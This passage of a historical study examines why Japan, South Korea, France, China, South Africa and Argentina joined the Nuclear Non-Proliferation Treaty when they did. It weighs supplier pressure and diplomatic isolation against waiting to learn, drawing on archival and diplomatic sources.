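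### Japan ratifies

The United States had to withdraw its own earlier advice before it could press Japan to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kissinger's briefing notes for President Ford's visit to Tokyo in November 1974 suggested that Ford welcome Japan's stated intention to ratify. But in February 1975 American officials noted that Yasuhiro Nakasone, a leading politician in the governing party, was citing Kissinger's earlier comments as proof that Washington had no special interest in the treaty. On 24 February the deputy secretary of state formally told Japan's ambassador that Kissinger wanted Japan to ratify as soon as possible.

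American signals about fuel were softer than Canada's demands on Italy. Officials said that treaty members would be better placed than non-members, and in September 1975 Kissinger told the Japanese government that ratification would simplify American exports of some nuclear materials and equipment. The American treatment of other buyers probably made this message more credible. Washington now demanded full-scope safeguards from Egypt and Israel, and signed no agreement with either before Japan ratified. In November 1975 the main nuclear exporters met in London to coordinate their controls. The American embassy reported that by February 1976 Japanese industrialists were convinced that future supplies depended on what Japan did about the treaty.

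The Diet, Japan's parliament, discussed ratification in May 1975 and again in March 1976. A government representative told a lower house committee that if Japan stayed out, suppliers' stricter rules for non-members would harm Japanese nuclear power. Japan became a party on 8 June 1976.

The evidence that pressure led to ratification is weaker for Japan than for Italy. Japan ratified two years after India's test, nuclear energy was only one of four main issues in the parliamentary debates, and Japan was also negotiating with the IAEA for part of that time. O'Mahoney accepts that other considerations mattered but calls American and Canadian leverage crucial to the decisions to ratify. In Japan's case, it seems safer to call that leverage important.

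### South Korea ratifies

South Korea wanted Canadian reactors partly for military reasons. Its first power reactor, then under construction, needed enriched uranium from the United States. The Canadian CANDU design ran on natural uranium, which many countries sold, and produced spent fuel from which plutonium could be extracted. South Korea also hoped to buy a Canadian research reactor of the type India had used to make plutonium for its nuclear test. Canada and South Korea had almost finished a nuclear cooperation agreement when India carried out that test. In June 1974 Canada presented stricter terms, and by the end of the year it had made South Korea's ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition of the sale.

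Jang's chronology casts doubt on two common explanations for South Korea's decision to join, both of which credit the United States instead. The Korea Economic Institute (2026) attributes the decision to American leverage over technical cooperation. Other scholars point to a resolution in Congress that would have delayed a loan for a second American reactor.

| Date | Canada and South Korea | United States |
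|---|---|---|
| 15 November 1974 | South Korea's foreign minister says in Ottawa that he "might" ask his government to ratify if the sale depends on it | |
| 19 December 1974 | The Canadian cabinet makes ratification a condition of the sale | |
| 20 January 1975 | Canada's ambassador says Ottawa will reconsider the sale if Seoul refuses | |
| 23–24 January 1975 | South Korean ministers recommend ratification | The State Department tells Canada that it has not made ratification a condition of any dealings with Seoul |
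| February 1975 | The South Korean prime minister approves | Agencies conclude that South Korea is in the first stage of developing nuclear weapons |
| 4 March 1975 | | Kissinger instructs the embassy in Seoul to press for ratification |
| 7 March 1975 | Park approves | A senator introduces the resolution on the loan |
| 19 March 1975 | The National Assembly approves | |
| 23 April 1975 | South Korea deposits its instrument in Washington | |

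Kissinger's instruction could have reached Park in time, but Jang found no evidence of a meeting at which the ambassador delivered it. The congressional resolution came too late to influence Park's decision. Seoul is fourteen hours ahead of Washington, and the foreign ministry told the American embassy of the decision the morning after Park made it. A Canadian diplomat had heard of the decision in confidence as early as 26 February, when Congress had not yet passed the resolution, although several historians write as if it had.

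The reactors were probably not Park's only reason for ratifying. His ministers recommended it whether or not the heavy-water project went ahead, and the foreign ministry feared that a refusal would make other countries suspicious. Those countries had grounds for suspicion, since South Korea kept negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant after it ratified. Canada signed the cooperation agreement only in January 1976, after American and Canadian pressure had led Seoul to give up the French deal. Park suspended the weapons programme in December 1976, twenty months after South Korea joined the treaty.

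### Learning, or a higher price for waiting

South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975 without the reassurance it had said it needed, as China and North Korea were still outside. In July 1974 the American embassy had expected Seoul to keep delaying until Japan and its other neighbours ratified, but Seoul ratified more than a year before Japan. O'Mahoney found no evidence that India's test directly changed South Korean views of the treaty. The consequences of staying out had changed, however, and now included losing the reactors.

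The South Korean case also conflicts with the option model's assumption that joining rules out building nuclear weapons. Park continued the weapons programme after ratification, and hoped that joining would get him reactors that could help it. The date of ratification is therefore weak evidence of when South Korea stopped trying to build the bomb.

Italy fits the model more closely. Its officials wrote down what they wanted to know, and the 1973 agreement gave them an answer about inspections. They also wanted to know whether other states would join. According to the Washington status list, none of the eight countries that the defence staff's note described as doubtful had become a party when Italy did. If that question had still guided the government, it would have waited, as the defence staff advised. Learning can explain much of Italy's delay up to 1973, but uranium and credits do more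 to explain why the delay ended.

The two explanations are harder to separate in Japan's case. Tighter export rules made staying outside the treaty a greater disadvantage, but they also eased the fear that the whole system was breaking down. In July 1975 the American embassy reported that these efforts had largely removed earlier Japanese doubts. A Japanese official who had been waiting to see whether the treaty would survive India's test could reasonably have decided that it would.

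All three governments learned how suppliers meant to treat non-members. This helped them judge the disadvantages of delay, but not whether they would one day need a weapon, so it had the same kind of effect as the rise in outside pressure in the numerical example.

### Whether membership affected nuclear supply

If suppliers' threats brought these states into the treaty, membership should have affected what a country could buy. Two earlier studies, both of which O'Mahoney disputes, suggest that it had little effect. Swango (2014) used diplomatic documents to argue that the treaty's negotiators had no shared understanding that nuclear assistance was being traded for non-proliferation promises, and that Washington was unwilling to use fuel as leverage. Fuhrmann (2009) compared many countries statistically and found that, on average, membership either had no effect on receiving peaceful nuclear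 technology or made a nuclear cooperation agreement less likely.

The dates resolve much of the disagreement with Swango. Nixon's 1969 order fits a government unwilling to use leverage, but records from 1974 onwards show American officials looking for ways to apply it. The United States could still impose a bargain six years after the negotiations, even though nobody had agreed on it at the time.

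O'Mahoney counters Fuhrmann by suggesting a selection effect. Suppose suppliers threaten five of ten buyers and leave the rest alone. The threatened five join, the other five stay out, and all ten keep their fuel. A comparison of members with non-members would find no difference in supply, even though the threat had changed five governments' decisions. This could explain why Fuhrmann found no positive effect, but it does not explain a negative one. The three cases cannot confirm the selection effect, because all three states ratified and nobody saw whether the suppliers would have carried out their threats.

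There is some reason to doubt that suppliers would always have refused to deal with countries outside the treaty. In March 1975 the CIA reported that Canada would make no nuclear deals with countries that had not ratified it. Yet within days of signing its agreement with South Korea in January 1976, Canada concluded a less strict one with Argentina, which stayed outside the treaty until 1995. South Korea had to ratify the treaty and give up the French reprocessing plant before Canada would sign, and it never got the research reactor. Fuhrmann may well be right about the average buyer, but the archives show that Canada's threats influenced South Korea, and very probably Italy, when both governments badly wanted what Canada was selling.

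## France and China, 1968 to 1992

France and China could join the NPT at any time without giving up any weapons, because both had tested before the cut-off date. They could also leave with their arsenals intact, so joining was much easier for them to reverse than for Italy or Japan. Under the option model, a state has little reason to delay a step it can easily undo. Yet both stayed out for about 24 years, three times as long as Japan. During that time they kept some freedom over exports, nuclear testing and diplomacy.

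### France refuses to sign but promises to comply

The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out its objections to the non-proliferation treaty in an April 1968 note to its embassies, *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. It saw the treaty as an American and Soviet effort to keep the world balance under joint control, which would "consolidate nuclear monopolies and legalize discrimination between States". The ministry did not want nuclear weapons to spread, but it thought that only disarmament by the states that had them could secure peace. France had refused to take part in the negotiations, would not tell other countries what to do, and expected the treaty to have "no implications for us".

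France refused to join the Treaty, but Armand Bérard, its representative at the United Nations, told the General Assembly that it would behave in future "exactly as the States complying with the Treaty" (translation from NonPro Archive's *France Signed the NPT*). *Rapport sur le projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité*, Senator Guy Cabanel's 1992 report on accession for the French Senate, dates this pledge to 12 June 1968 and treats it as the basis of French policy for the next 23 years.

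The historian Georges-Henri Soutou (2011), in *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire*, argues that President Charles de Gaulle refused to join mainly because he was building a French nuclear force. This explains well why de Gaulle stayed out of the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests, since France still needed such tests. It explains less well why he stayed out of the NPT, which did not limit French weapons. De Gaulle also objected to the legal inequality between the two classes of member, and doubted that any treaty would stop a determined state from building a bomb.

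A less flattering explanation is that France was free-riding. The treaty would bind West Germany, making France safer whether or not France signed. The US government seems to have suspected this. Soutou is unconvinced, because de Gaulle often said that West Germany could build a bomb if it chose to, with or without the treaty, and because West Germany's acceptance of the treaty damaged de Gaulle's plans for a European defence independent of the United States. But France could benefit without having planned to, because when West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975, it became legally bound not to acquire nuclear weapons, while France took on no obligation in return.

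### French exports and the change of 1976

In the early 1970s the French atomic energy commission set out to master every stage of nuclear fuel production, from mining uranium to reprocessing spent fuel. By the end of the decade, Soutou writes, France was the only country besides the United States and the Soviet Union that could guarantee buyers of its reactors every kind of fuel. France sold power reactors to South Africa and Iran, and a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. It also sold Iraq a research reactor fuelled by uranium enriched to 93 per cent, and more than 50 kilograms of that fuel a year, enough for four or five bombs. Israel bombed the reactor in 1981.

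For these contracts, the advantage France kept by staying outside the treaty was probably more political than legal. Members could make safeguarded sales too, and the Iraqi agreement provided for IAEA inspections, so a French government inside the treaty might have signed the same contract. It would then have had to defend the sale to the other members at their review conferences every five years.

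French policy changed in 1976. India's test two years earlier had shown that IAEA controls were not enough to stop a country developing a bomb. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who became president in 1974, did not share the widespread French view that nuclear weapons made the world more stable. His prime minister, Jacques Chirac, had negotiated the controversial sales. Giscard replaced Chirac in the summer of 1976 and took back control of nuclear exports. In September he set up a council of ministers to supervise them. On 11 October the council declared that France would not help nuclear weapons to spread and would tighten the conditions on its sales, but would keep control of its own export policy.

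Under the new policy, France refused to sell Iran a reprocessing plant like Pakistan's. In 1978 it stopped delivering equipment to Pakistan, which had rejected a redesign that would have prevented the plant from producing weapons-grade plutonium. France also adopted the common export guidelines that the main suppliers had drawn up in London. According to a 2018 report by France's National Assembly, the country complied with the treaty from about this time without belonging to it.

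France still rejected the American view that suppliers should sell only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards. Cabanel explains that French officials feared such a rule would push buyers to trade with one another or with China, or to build their own enrichment and reprocessing plants, which nobody would inspect.

### Join now, or wait until 1994?

By 1990 France was taking part in most international work against proliferation. In June European Community leaders meeting in Dublin adopted a declaration on proliferation that France had proposed, and in August France sent an observer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference for the first time. Answering the deputy Deprez's written question *Traite de non-proliferation nucleaire*, the government later described accession as the logical next step after this work.

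A British record of a conversation about French policy, dated 8 May 1991, shows that the accession date was still undecided less than four weeks before France announced its decision. According to the NonPro Archive's summary, *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95*, Paris was considering whether to join immediately or put off the decision until 1994. France's isolation within the European Community favoured joining, especially as the members were moving towards a common foreign policy, but membership might weaken the argument for keeping nuclear export controls out of the Community's hands.

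The summary mentions nothing that French officials hoped to learn by 1994. The most likely reason for choosing that year is that France would still have had a vote at the 1995 conference on extending the treaty. Waiting until 1994 would have postponed whatever inconvenience membership involved, but it would also have left France the exception in Europe for three more years.

President François Mitterrand announced on 3 June 1991 that France would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as part of a wider arms control plan. The Gulf War had ended that spring, and President Bush had proposed an arms control plan for the Middle East five days earlier. French officials thought the American plan too narrow, and some felt that it favoured Israel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact*. The same article quotes Claire Tréan, a commentator in *Le Monde*,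 who wrote that the decision would "put no new constraint on France" but should make its statements on disarmament more credible.

### What the Senate thought France would give up

In January 1992, foreign minister Roland Dumas told parliament that France would not need new export laws and would face no additional controls. He made these points in the bill to authorise accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, *Projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération des armes* (Dumas 1992). Cabanel, reporting to the Senate in April, agreed that the practical effect would be fairly limited and called accession an "essentially political" gesture. He also examined whether it might harm exports or nuclear testing.

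In September 1991 France adopted the rule it had resisted since the 1970s, and stopped accepting new contracts for sensitive nuclear goods with countries that refused full-scope safeguards. The rule cost France exports, and Cabanel lists India, Pakistan, Algeria, Cuba and Israel among the customers it excluded. Existing contracts could continue, and the government could make exceptions for the safety of existing plants.

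The British document suggests that the new rule did not result from accession, although Cabanel presents it that way. French officials were already prepared to adopt the rule in May 1991, before they had decided about the treaty. Their main difficulty was what to do about India's fuel contracts, which were renewable, and an outline agreement with Pakistan. On its face, the treaty did not require the rule. France could have joined without adopting it, or adopted it without joining, so the lost sales are a poor measure of what France gave up by joining.

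Testing was more contentious. Dumas had said in January that nothing would change in law and that France would keep carrying out the minimum number of tests it needed. On 8 April, Prime Minister Pierre Bérégovoy announced that Mitterrand had suspended them. *Les premières décisions françaises* (2026), a short history of the decision by the French atomic energy commission (CEA), counts accession among the circumstances that led the government to reconsider testing. Cabanel insisted that the treaty did not require a halt, since only its preamble mentions ending tests, and a preamble is not binding in the way the articles are. He was plainly annoyed by the suspension, which he said had bypassed the usual channels. He also thought France had thrown away a bargaining chip for 1995, when Mexico and other non-aligned countries intended to make the treaty's extension depend on a test ban.

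Later events supported his reading of the law. France resumed testing in September 1995, three years after joining the treaty. The Assemblée nationale counts five more tests, while Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* counts six. France therefore had not needed to stay outside the treaty to protect its testing, although membership exposed it to more criticism for those tests.

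### China outside the treaty

China objected to the treaty on similar grounds, in harsher language. In the 1960s it openly supported the spread of nuclear weapons as a way of "breaking the hegemony of the superpowers", according to The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation*. In the 1970s it called the treaty a conspiracy between Washington and Moscow. It also complained that the nuclear-weapon states had not promised not to use their weapons against states without them, according to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

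In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann 2016), Sha, who led the Chinese delegation at the 1995 conference, described China's early attitude to the treaty. Other governments had negotiated it before the People's Republic entered the United Nations. Most Western countries had no diplomatic relations with China, and the United States was trying to isolate it. "Why should we join?" Sha asked. He said China had developed its own bomb because both superpowers had threatened it with theirs. Sha was speaking more than twenty years later and got several dates wrong, including that of China's accession, so his account is better evidence of attitudes than of the order of events.

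The change began when Deng Xiaoping opened the economy. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and promised to place its nuclear exports under safeguards. Sha recalled that Chinese officials had seen the agency as a watchdog for the rich countries but came to value its help in bringing their new nuclear industry up to technical standards. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *In the Nuclear Field*, a safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1989, China joined a convention on protecting nuclear material the same year, and it joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the seabed in February 1991. Officials could therefore see how inspections and international rules worked in practice before China joined the NPT.

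China also used its freedom in ways that France did not. According to *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a study of Chinese and American negotiations, China gave Pakistan a basic bomb design and highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s. A member of the treaty could not lawfully have given this help. A Pakistani bomb would prevent India from dominating South Asia, and might spare China from having to choose between fighting India and letting Pakistan be defeated. Chinese organisations also sold nuclear equipment and materials without safeguards to countries in Latin America and Africa that were interested in nuclear weapons.

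By 1991 this freedom was less valuable to China. China had continued to assist Pakistan in the later 1980s, but on a smaller scale, and American officials believed that Pakistan had produced its first device by 1989. China would therefore be promising not to do something it had largely finished doing. No Chinese document in Medeiros's study shows leaders reasoning this way, but it would help explain why China accepted a promise in 1991 that would have required it to give up more in 1981.

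### The last nuclear power left outside

In early 1991 American satellites showed that China had spent three years building a reactor in the Algerian desert. It was not under safeguards. China answered on 30 April that it had no duty to ask for inspections because it had signed the contract in February 1983, before joining the IAEA. Algeria soon agreed to accept inspections. The project had been less secret than Washington supposed, because in 1988 Chinese officials had given a copy of the contract to the American ambassador for non-proliferation, whose office failed to tell the rest of the government.

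Staying outside the treaty made such disputes worse for China. Medeiros found that most people in Washington took China's absence as a sign that it cared little about proliferation. The news from Algeria also came while Congress was debating whether to renew China's normal trade terms, two years after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. Senator Joseph Biden said China was becoming "a rogue elephant among the community of nations" and wanted to tie the trade terms to its conduct on proliferation.

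France announced its decision during this argument. Until then, Chinese diplomats could point to a Western democracy that had also tested nuclear weapons, refused to join the treaty, and complained that it was discriminatory. The Los Angeles Times observed that China was now the only permanent member of the Security Council that had not agreed to the treaty. Later in June, the American under-secretary of state Reginald Bartholomew went to Beijing, largely to persuade China to sign.

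On 10 August, less than ten weeks after Mitterrand's announcement, Premier Li Peng said that China had decided in principle to join. He chose to tell the Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, the first head of government from a major industrial democracy to visit China since the killings of 1989. The Los Angeles Times reported in *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* that the visit restored normal relations with Japan, which had long urged states outside the treaty to sign.

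It is hard to say how much France's decision influenced China's. The timing suggests some influence, which is plausible because refusing to join harms a government's diplomatic standing more when it is the only one refusing than when it is one of two. But the quarrel over Algeria, the trade debate and the wish to repair relations with Japan also gave China reasons to join that summer. When Heilmann asked Sha how China had come to support the treaty, Sha did not mention France's decision. Cabanel thought that the new international situation had moved France, China and South Africa alike, and South Africa did accede on 10 July, between the French and Chinese announcements. If all three governments were responding to the end of the Cold War, China might have joined at about the same time without the French example.

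There is better evidence that isolation mattered in a similar episode five years later. After France carried out its last nuclear test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had already suspended its grants to China over the tests, and China's Central Asian neighbours were protesting. China tested for the last time that July, then announced a moratorium and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its official statement described the moratorium as partly a response to appeals from states without nuclear weapons. Gill and Medeiros conclude that foreign opinion was an important influence on the decision, which Chinese weapons scientists opposed. This episode makes it more plausible that isolation also mattered in the first, although two episodes involving the same two states do not establish a general rule.

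The French announcement left China exposed even though France was not yet legally bound. China deposited its instrument of accession on 9 March 1992. France needed parliamentary approval and did not accede until 3 August, fourteen months after Mitterrand's speech, so it was the last of the five to join.

Disputes about Chinese exports continued after China joined. The United States still objected to China's nuclear dealings with Iran, and to its help for Pakistani plants that were not under safeguards, until China made a further promise about such plants in May 1996.

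### Had either government been waiting to learn?

French officials learned something important while France was outside the treaty, but they learned it in the 1970s. Soutou writes that after India's test, French elites began to accept that de Gaulle had been wrong to suppose that more nuclear powers would weaken the superpowers' dominance. The government responded by changing its export policy. A state waiting to learn this before joining would have joined soon afterwards, but France waited another fifteen years. By the time it acceded, it had long since decided how it would behave, and Dumas's bill describes accession as formalising an existing commitment.

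Most of the changes Dumas cited for 1991 were in France's circumstances. East-West tension had eased, the Gulf War had made governments more worried about proliferation, and the European Community was planning a common foreign policy. An independent position between the two blocs was worth less once they were no longer hostile. Nothing in the bill, the Senate report or the summary of the British document suggests that the government had been waiting for the answer to a particular question.

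If France and China learned something by waiting, it was most likely whether the superpowers would disarm, since both had dismissed the treaty as a substitute for disarmament. Sha said that China changed its position because "the trend was very clear" after a series of agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Li made his announcement ten days after the superpowers signed a treaty to cut their strategic nuclear arsenals by about a third. This is some evidence that China learned from waiting. The evidence is weaker for France, because Mitterrand repeated in his plan of June 1991 that France would not reduce its own forces until the superpowers had cut theirs much further. France joined even though he evidently did not think they had disarmed enough.

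Chinese accounts of the decision cite both new beliefs and new interests. Medeiros reports that officials began to see the treaty as good for China's security in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and CGTN dates the change to the 1980s. *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, by the historian Xin Zhan (2022), instead links it to China's rising status after the Cold War, when arms control became an important part of its dealings with other major powers. Gill and Medeiros thought it was no coincidence that China joined while trying to repair its image after Tiananmen. Sha's explanation has something of both. He mentioned the trend towards disarmament and also said that a big country "should at least show our willingness". He did not recall that the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, the most obvious proliferation news of 1991, affected China's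 view of the treaty.

For both governments, the disadvantages of waiting to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty were mostly diplomatic. By 1991, staying out separated each from countries whose cooperation it wanted. This had done France little harm before the European Community began to coordinate its foreign policy. China probably gained more than France from its years outside the treaty, through its help to Pakistan, but it also attracted more suspicion. China gained influence soon after joining. Before the 1995 conference, the other four nuclear-weapon states worked hard to win its support for extending the treaty indefinitely, because they saw it as the only one of the five that might refuse.

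Sha says that Chinese officials all agreed that the treaty had worked and should continue, but disagreed about how long. When he arrived in New York, he learned that Beijing had decided to support an extension of only 25 years. He says he got the decision reversed by arguing that China should not oppose the many developing countries that wanted the treaty to be permanent, that a fixed term would give states 25 years to prepare to build a bomb, and that a majority already favored permanence. If his account is right, China joined in 1992 without having decided whether the treaty should be permanent.

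## South Africa, Argentina and Ukraine in the 1990s

South Africa, Argentina and Ukraine, unlike France and China, could join the NPT only as non-nuclear-weapon states, and they had more to give up than most other states that joined on those terms. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs, Argentina had developed its own technology for enriching uranium, and Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up. All three joined between July 1991 and February 1995.

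### South Africa builds six bombs and destroys them

South Africans learned about the bombs only after the government had dismantled them. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, De Klerk (1993) told parliament on 24 March 1993 that the country had planned seven nuclear devices and completed six. The government had considered seven the minimum needed to carry out a test and still have a credible deterrent. If the situation in southern Africa became serious enough, it planned to tell a major power such as the United States about the weapons in confidence, hoping to persuade it to intervene. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, each bomb contained 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a modified bomber could have carried it.

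De Klerk traced the programme to 1974. *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (Van Wyk and Möser, 2019), which draws on South African, British and American archives, dates the formal decision to build weapons to 1978. By then Portuguese rule in Angola had collapsed and Cuban troops had arrived there with Soviet support. South Africa was under an arms embargo and thought nobody would come to its aid.

The war in Angola had made the bomb seem necessary to South Africa, and the end of the war removed the main argument for keeping it. South African and Cuban forces fought to a stalemate in 1987. In December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed a settlement that provided for the independence of Namibia, then under South African rule, and the withdrawal of 50,000 Cuban troops. Soviet support for South Africa's opponents dwindled soon afterwards.

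Some officials had turned against the bomb before the settlement. In September 1988 the foreign ministry argued in an internal memorandum that the weapons had not deterred anyone. It said that guerrilla attacks, boycotts and sanctions had continued, and that it was hard to name a target in the "sparsely populated openness of Africa". The ministry also feared that revealing the bombs might provoke the superpowers to act first. The state arms company, Armscor, and the Atomic Energy Corporation still wanted to keep the weapons and to keep other countries uncertain about them.

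De Klerk became president in September 1989 and ordered an end to the programme in November. On 26 February 1990 he ordered the destruction of the six bombs and the unfinished seventh. He later told Möser that the changes in the region had "robbed those who might have been against my decision" of their arguments. The government had learned that the threat it built the weapons to meet was receding. But this led it to dismantle the bombs, and accession was only the last step in the plan that followed.

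The government also expected to lose power, because free elections would almost certainly bring the African National Congress (ANC) to office. It released Nelson Mandela, the ANC's best-known leader, in February 1990. Niel Barnard, who headed the intelligence service at the time, later said he had worried that the ANC would end up with the weapons. The Atomic Energy Corporation wanted South Africa to join the NPT quickly for a similar reason. De Klerk never gave this worry as a motive, and Waldo Stumpf, a nuclear official who helped to dismantle the bombs, thought de Klerk mainly wanted to avoid complicating an already difficult transfer of power.

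Whatever de Klerk's own motive was, the prospect of an ANC government reduced what his government could gain by waiting. An option has little value to a government that expects its opponents to be the ones using it. Ministers could therefore have been willing to give up the bomb even if they were still unsure whether the country might need it one day.

The role of sanctions is less clear. Foreign minister Pik Botha had told de Klerk that improving relations with the world required releasing Mandela and giving up the bomb to join the NPT. But most of the sanctions were a response to apartheid, so disarming alone would not have lifted them. VeSPoTec's *Disarmament dividend*, a summary of later work by Möser, concludes that promising sanctions relief is a poor way to disarm a country sanctioned for several reasons at once.

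### What South Africa bargained for

South Africa had been using the prospect of accession in its diplomacy for some time. *From the nuclear laager to the non-proliferation club*, a study of its relations with the treaty, dates the first sign that it intended to join to 1987. According to a 1988 assessment summarised in NonPro Archive's *South Africa* (2023), President P. W. Botha, de Klerk's predecessor, saw political, technical and economic reasons to join but feared a backlash before municipal elections. The assessment predicted that his government would probably open negotiations, seek concessions from nuclear suppliers and commitments from the IAEA, and use every opportunity to delay. It also predicted that South Africa would be unlikely to give up its weapons capability even if it joined.

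De Klerk proved that last prediction wrong, but South Africa did not accede until more than sixteen months after he ordered its bombs destroyed. Van Wyk and Möser give two main reasons for the delay. The government feared that right-wing voters, who were already hostile to its reforms, would see accession as a sell-out. It also wanted benefits in return, including a return to full participation in the IAEA, nuclear cooperation with other African countries, and support for making Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

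The dismantling was secret, so the government could not openly offer it in exchange for anything. It could, however, offer to join the treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been seeking in talks since 1988. South African diplomats tied joining to the accession of neighbouring states that were also outside the treaty. In *South African Movement towards NPT Signature, 1990–1991*, Möser (2024) explains that this regional approach also helped de Klerk at home, because he could present joining as part of a deal that made southern Africa safer rather than as a concession to foreign pressure.

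This bargaining had some success. Mozambique, Zambia and Tanzania joined the treaty before South Africa did, although Angola stayed out until 1996. Barnard told Möser that he and others had also drawn up a "wish list" of things Western governments should grant in return for accession, but nobody conveyed it to Washington or London.

South Africa announced its decision on 27 June 1991, the same month it repealed some of the main apartheid laws. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa to Sign Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* observed that the timing seemed designed to remove another obstacle to lifting sanctions. Botha held a signing ceremony in Pretoria on 8 July, and accession followed on 10 July. In September South Africa returned to the IAEA's General Conference after twelve years' absence. De Klerk credited accession with ending American nuclear sanctions and opening the way to cooperation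 with African states.

Most of these gains came from membership rather than the delay, and South Africa would probably have received them earlier if it had joined in 1990. Its neighbours' accession is the gain most likely to have come from waiting.

### Concealment after accession

The order of events allowed South Africa to hide its former weapons programme for nearly two years after joining the NPT. A new member has to declare the nuclear material and facilities it holds on the date its safeguards agreement enters into force, which for South Africa was 16 September 1991. The dismantling teams had orders to finish by the end of that month and to destroy the programme's documents. South Africa gave inspectors an inventory of the material it held on 30 September. De Klerk later pointed out that the treaty did not oblige him to say what the material had been used for.

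At the press conference in June 1991, Botha said that South Africa could produce a nuclear weapon but declined to say whether it had ever made one. On 11 July, the day after accession, the CIA judged in *South Africa* (1991) that the government had probably not decided whether to declare all its weapons-grade uranium. The CIA thought the government might even keep a stockpile of weapon components, whose discovery could damage the treaty's credibility.

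In September 1992 the IAEA reported, after many inspections, that it had found nothing to suggest that the inventory was incomplete. But suspicions continued. Iraq had recently turned out to have a secret weapons programme despite having joined the treaty, and both the ANC and the American government demanded that South Africa disclose everything about its nuclear past. De Klerk told parliament that the allegations were harming the country's nuclear exports, and that he was therefore revealing more than the treaty required. Inspectors visited the former weapons facilities between April and August 1993 and confirmed that South Africa had dismantled the programme.

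Joining the treaty reassured other governments less than its legal effect would suggest. In July 1991 they knew that South Africa had promised not to have nuclear weapons, but they did not know that it had just destroyed six. A country that joins after years of suspicion may have to show much more than the treaty requires before other governments believe it.

### Argentina's case against the treaty

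Argentina, like France and China, considered the NPT discriminatory, and it refused to join for almost thirty years. *The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't* (Carasales, 1999), by a retired Argentine ambassador who had taken part in the country's nuclear diplomacy, adds that the treaty required more of Argentina than of most members. A country without a nuclear industry gave up little by accepting inspections, but Argentina had opened its first nuclear power station in 1974, and by the end of 1983 it had built a heavy-water plant and learned to enrich uranium. It could then make its own reactor fuel, using technology that can also produce material for a bomb.

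Argentina accepted safeguards on plants that it built with foreign help but not on those it built alone. Carasales believes that this was partly a bargaining tactic. When a foreign government hesitated to approve a sale, Argentine officials told it that IAEA inspectors could visit the plant if the sale went ahead, but that Argentina would otherwise develop the technology itself, at greater expense and without inspections. Officials of the atomic energy commission said that the tactic often worked, though Carasales could not point to particular sales. It would have stopped working if Argentina had accepted full-scope safeguards, because the inspectors would then have come in either case.

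Carasales also suggests a reason that no Argentine government gave in public. Brazil, the country's traditional rival, had a similar nuclear programme and had not accepted full-scope safeguards either. If Brazil had exploded a nuclear device, Argentina would have felt obliged to do the same, so it was reluctant to give up the legal right to respond. This is almost a textbook example of the option value of waiting. The evidence for this motive is indirect, but the question was already under discussion in 1974, when the strategist General Juan Guglielmelli published an article about Argentina, Brazil and the bomb. The article proposed an agreement that would make such precautions unnecessary.

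Whether Argentina was also preparing to build a weapon is disputed. Carasales insists it never had a weapons programme. In *Argentina and the Bomb* (2000), an exchange of letters about the article, the American scholar Aaron Karp accepted that no government had ordered a bomb but thought powerful groups had wanted to keep the option open. Karp pointed to the navy's leadership of the nuclear programme and to the air force's medium-range missile, the Condor 2, which would have made little sense without a nuclear warhead. Carasales replied that suspicion was not proof and should not justify sanctions.

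The two positions are closer than they seem, because in Carasales's own account Argentina's government feared Brazil and so had a reason to hedge.

### How Argentina and Brazil learned to check each other

In September 1982, when Argentina and Brazil were both under military rule, American intelligence warned that if Argentina built a nuclear device, Brazil might race to build one too. But the two countries had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and an LSE report finds that they became more open with each other before civilian rule returned. *How Argentina and Brazil Stepped Back from a Nuclear Race* (Matias Spektor, Americas Quarterly, 2015) attributes much of this to shared resentment of President Carter's attempts to stop other countries from selling them sensitive technology. Both governments considered those attempts a greater threat than each other's nuclear work.

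Argentina and Brazil began with small gestures. Before Argentina announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, its military government sent a private letter to Brazil's president. The civilian presidents who followed, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, visited each other's enrichment plants, which no inspector had seen, and the two countries' scientists began exchanging visits.

These visits built trust but allowed little verification. In August 1986 a Brazilian newspaper reported that the air force had drilled deep shafts for nuclear tests at a site in the north. Brazil told Argentina that the shafts were for storing nuclear waste. Sarney later took pride in how well the relationship survived the episode, which showed that the two governments could talk. But Argentina had no right to inspect the site, so it had to decide whether to believe the explanation.

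An American congressman, Paul Findley, had suggested mutual inspections in 1977. Brazil rejected the idea at first, but Argentine officials kept returning to it. Carasales (1995), in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, traces how the two countries moved from visits to binding inspections:

- In November 1990 Presidents Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil agreed on a common system of accounting for all nuclear material in both countries.
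- In July 1991 the two governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons and renounced peaceful nuclear explosions. It also created a joint inspection agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).
- In December 1991 they signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that put all their nuclear material under full-scope safeguards.
- In 1994 both brought into force the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which makes Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone, after its members had approved amendments that gave special inspections to the IAEA.

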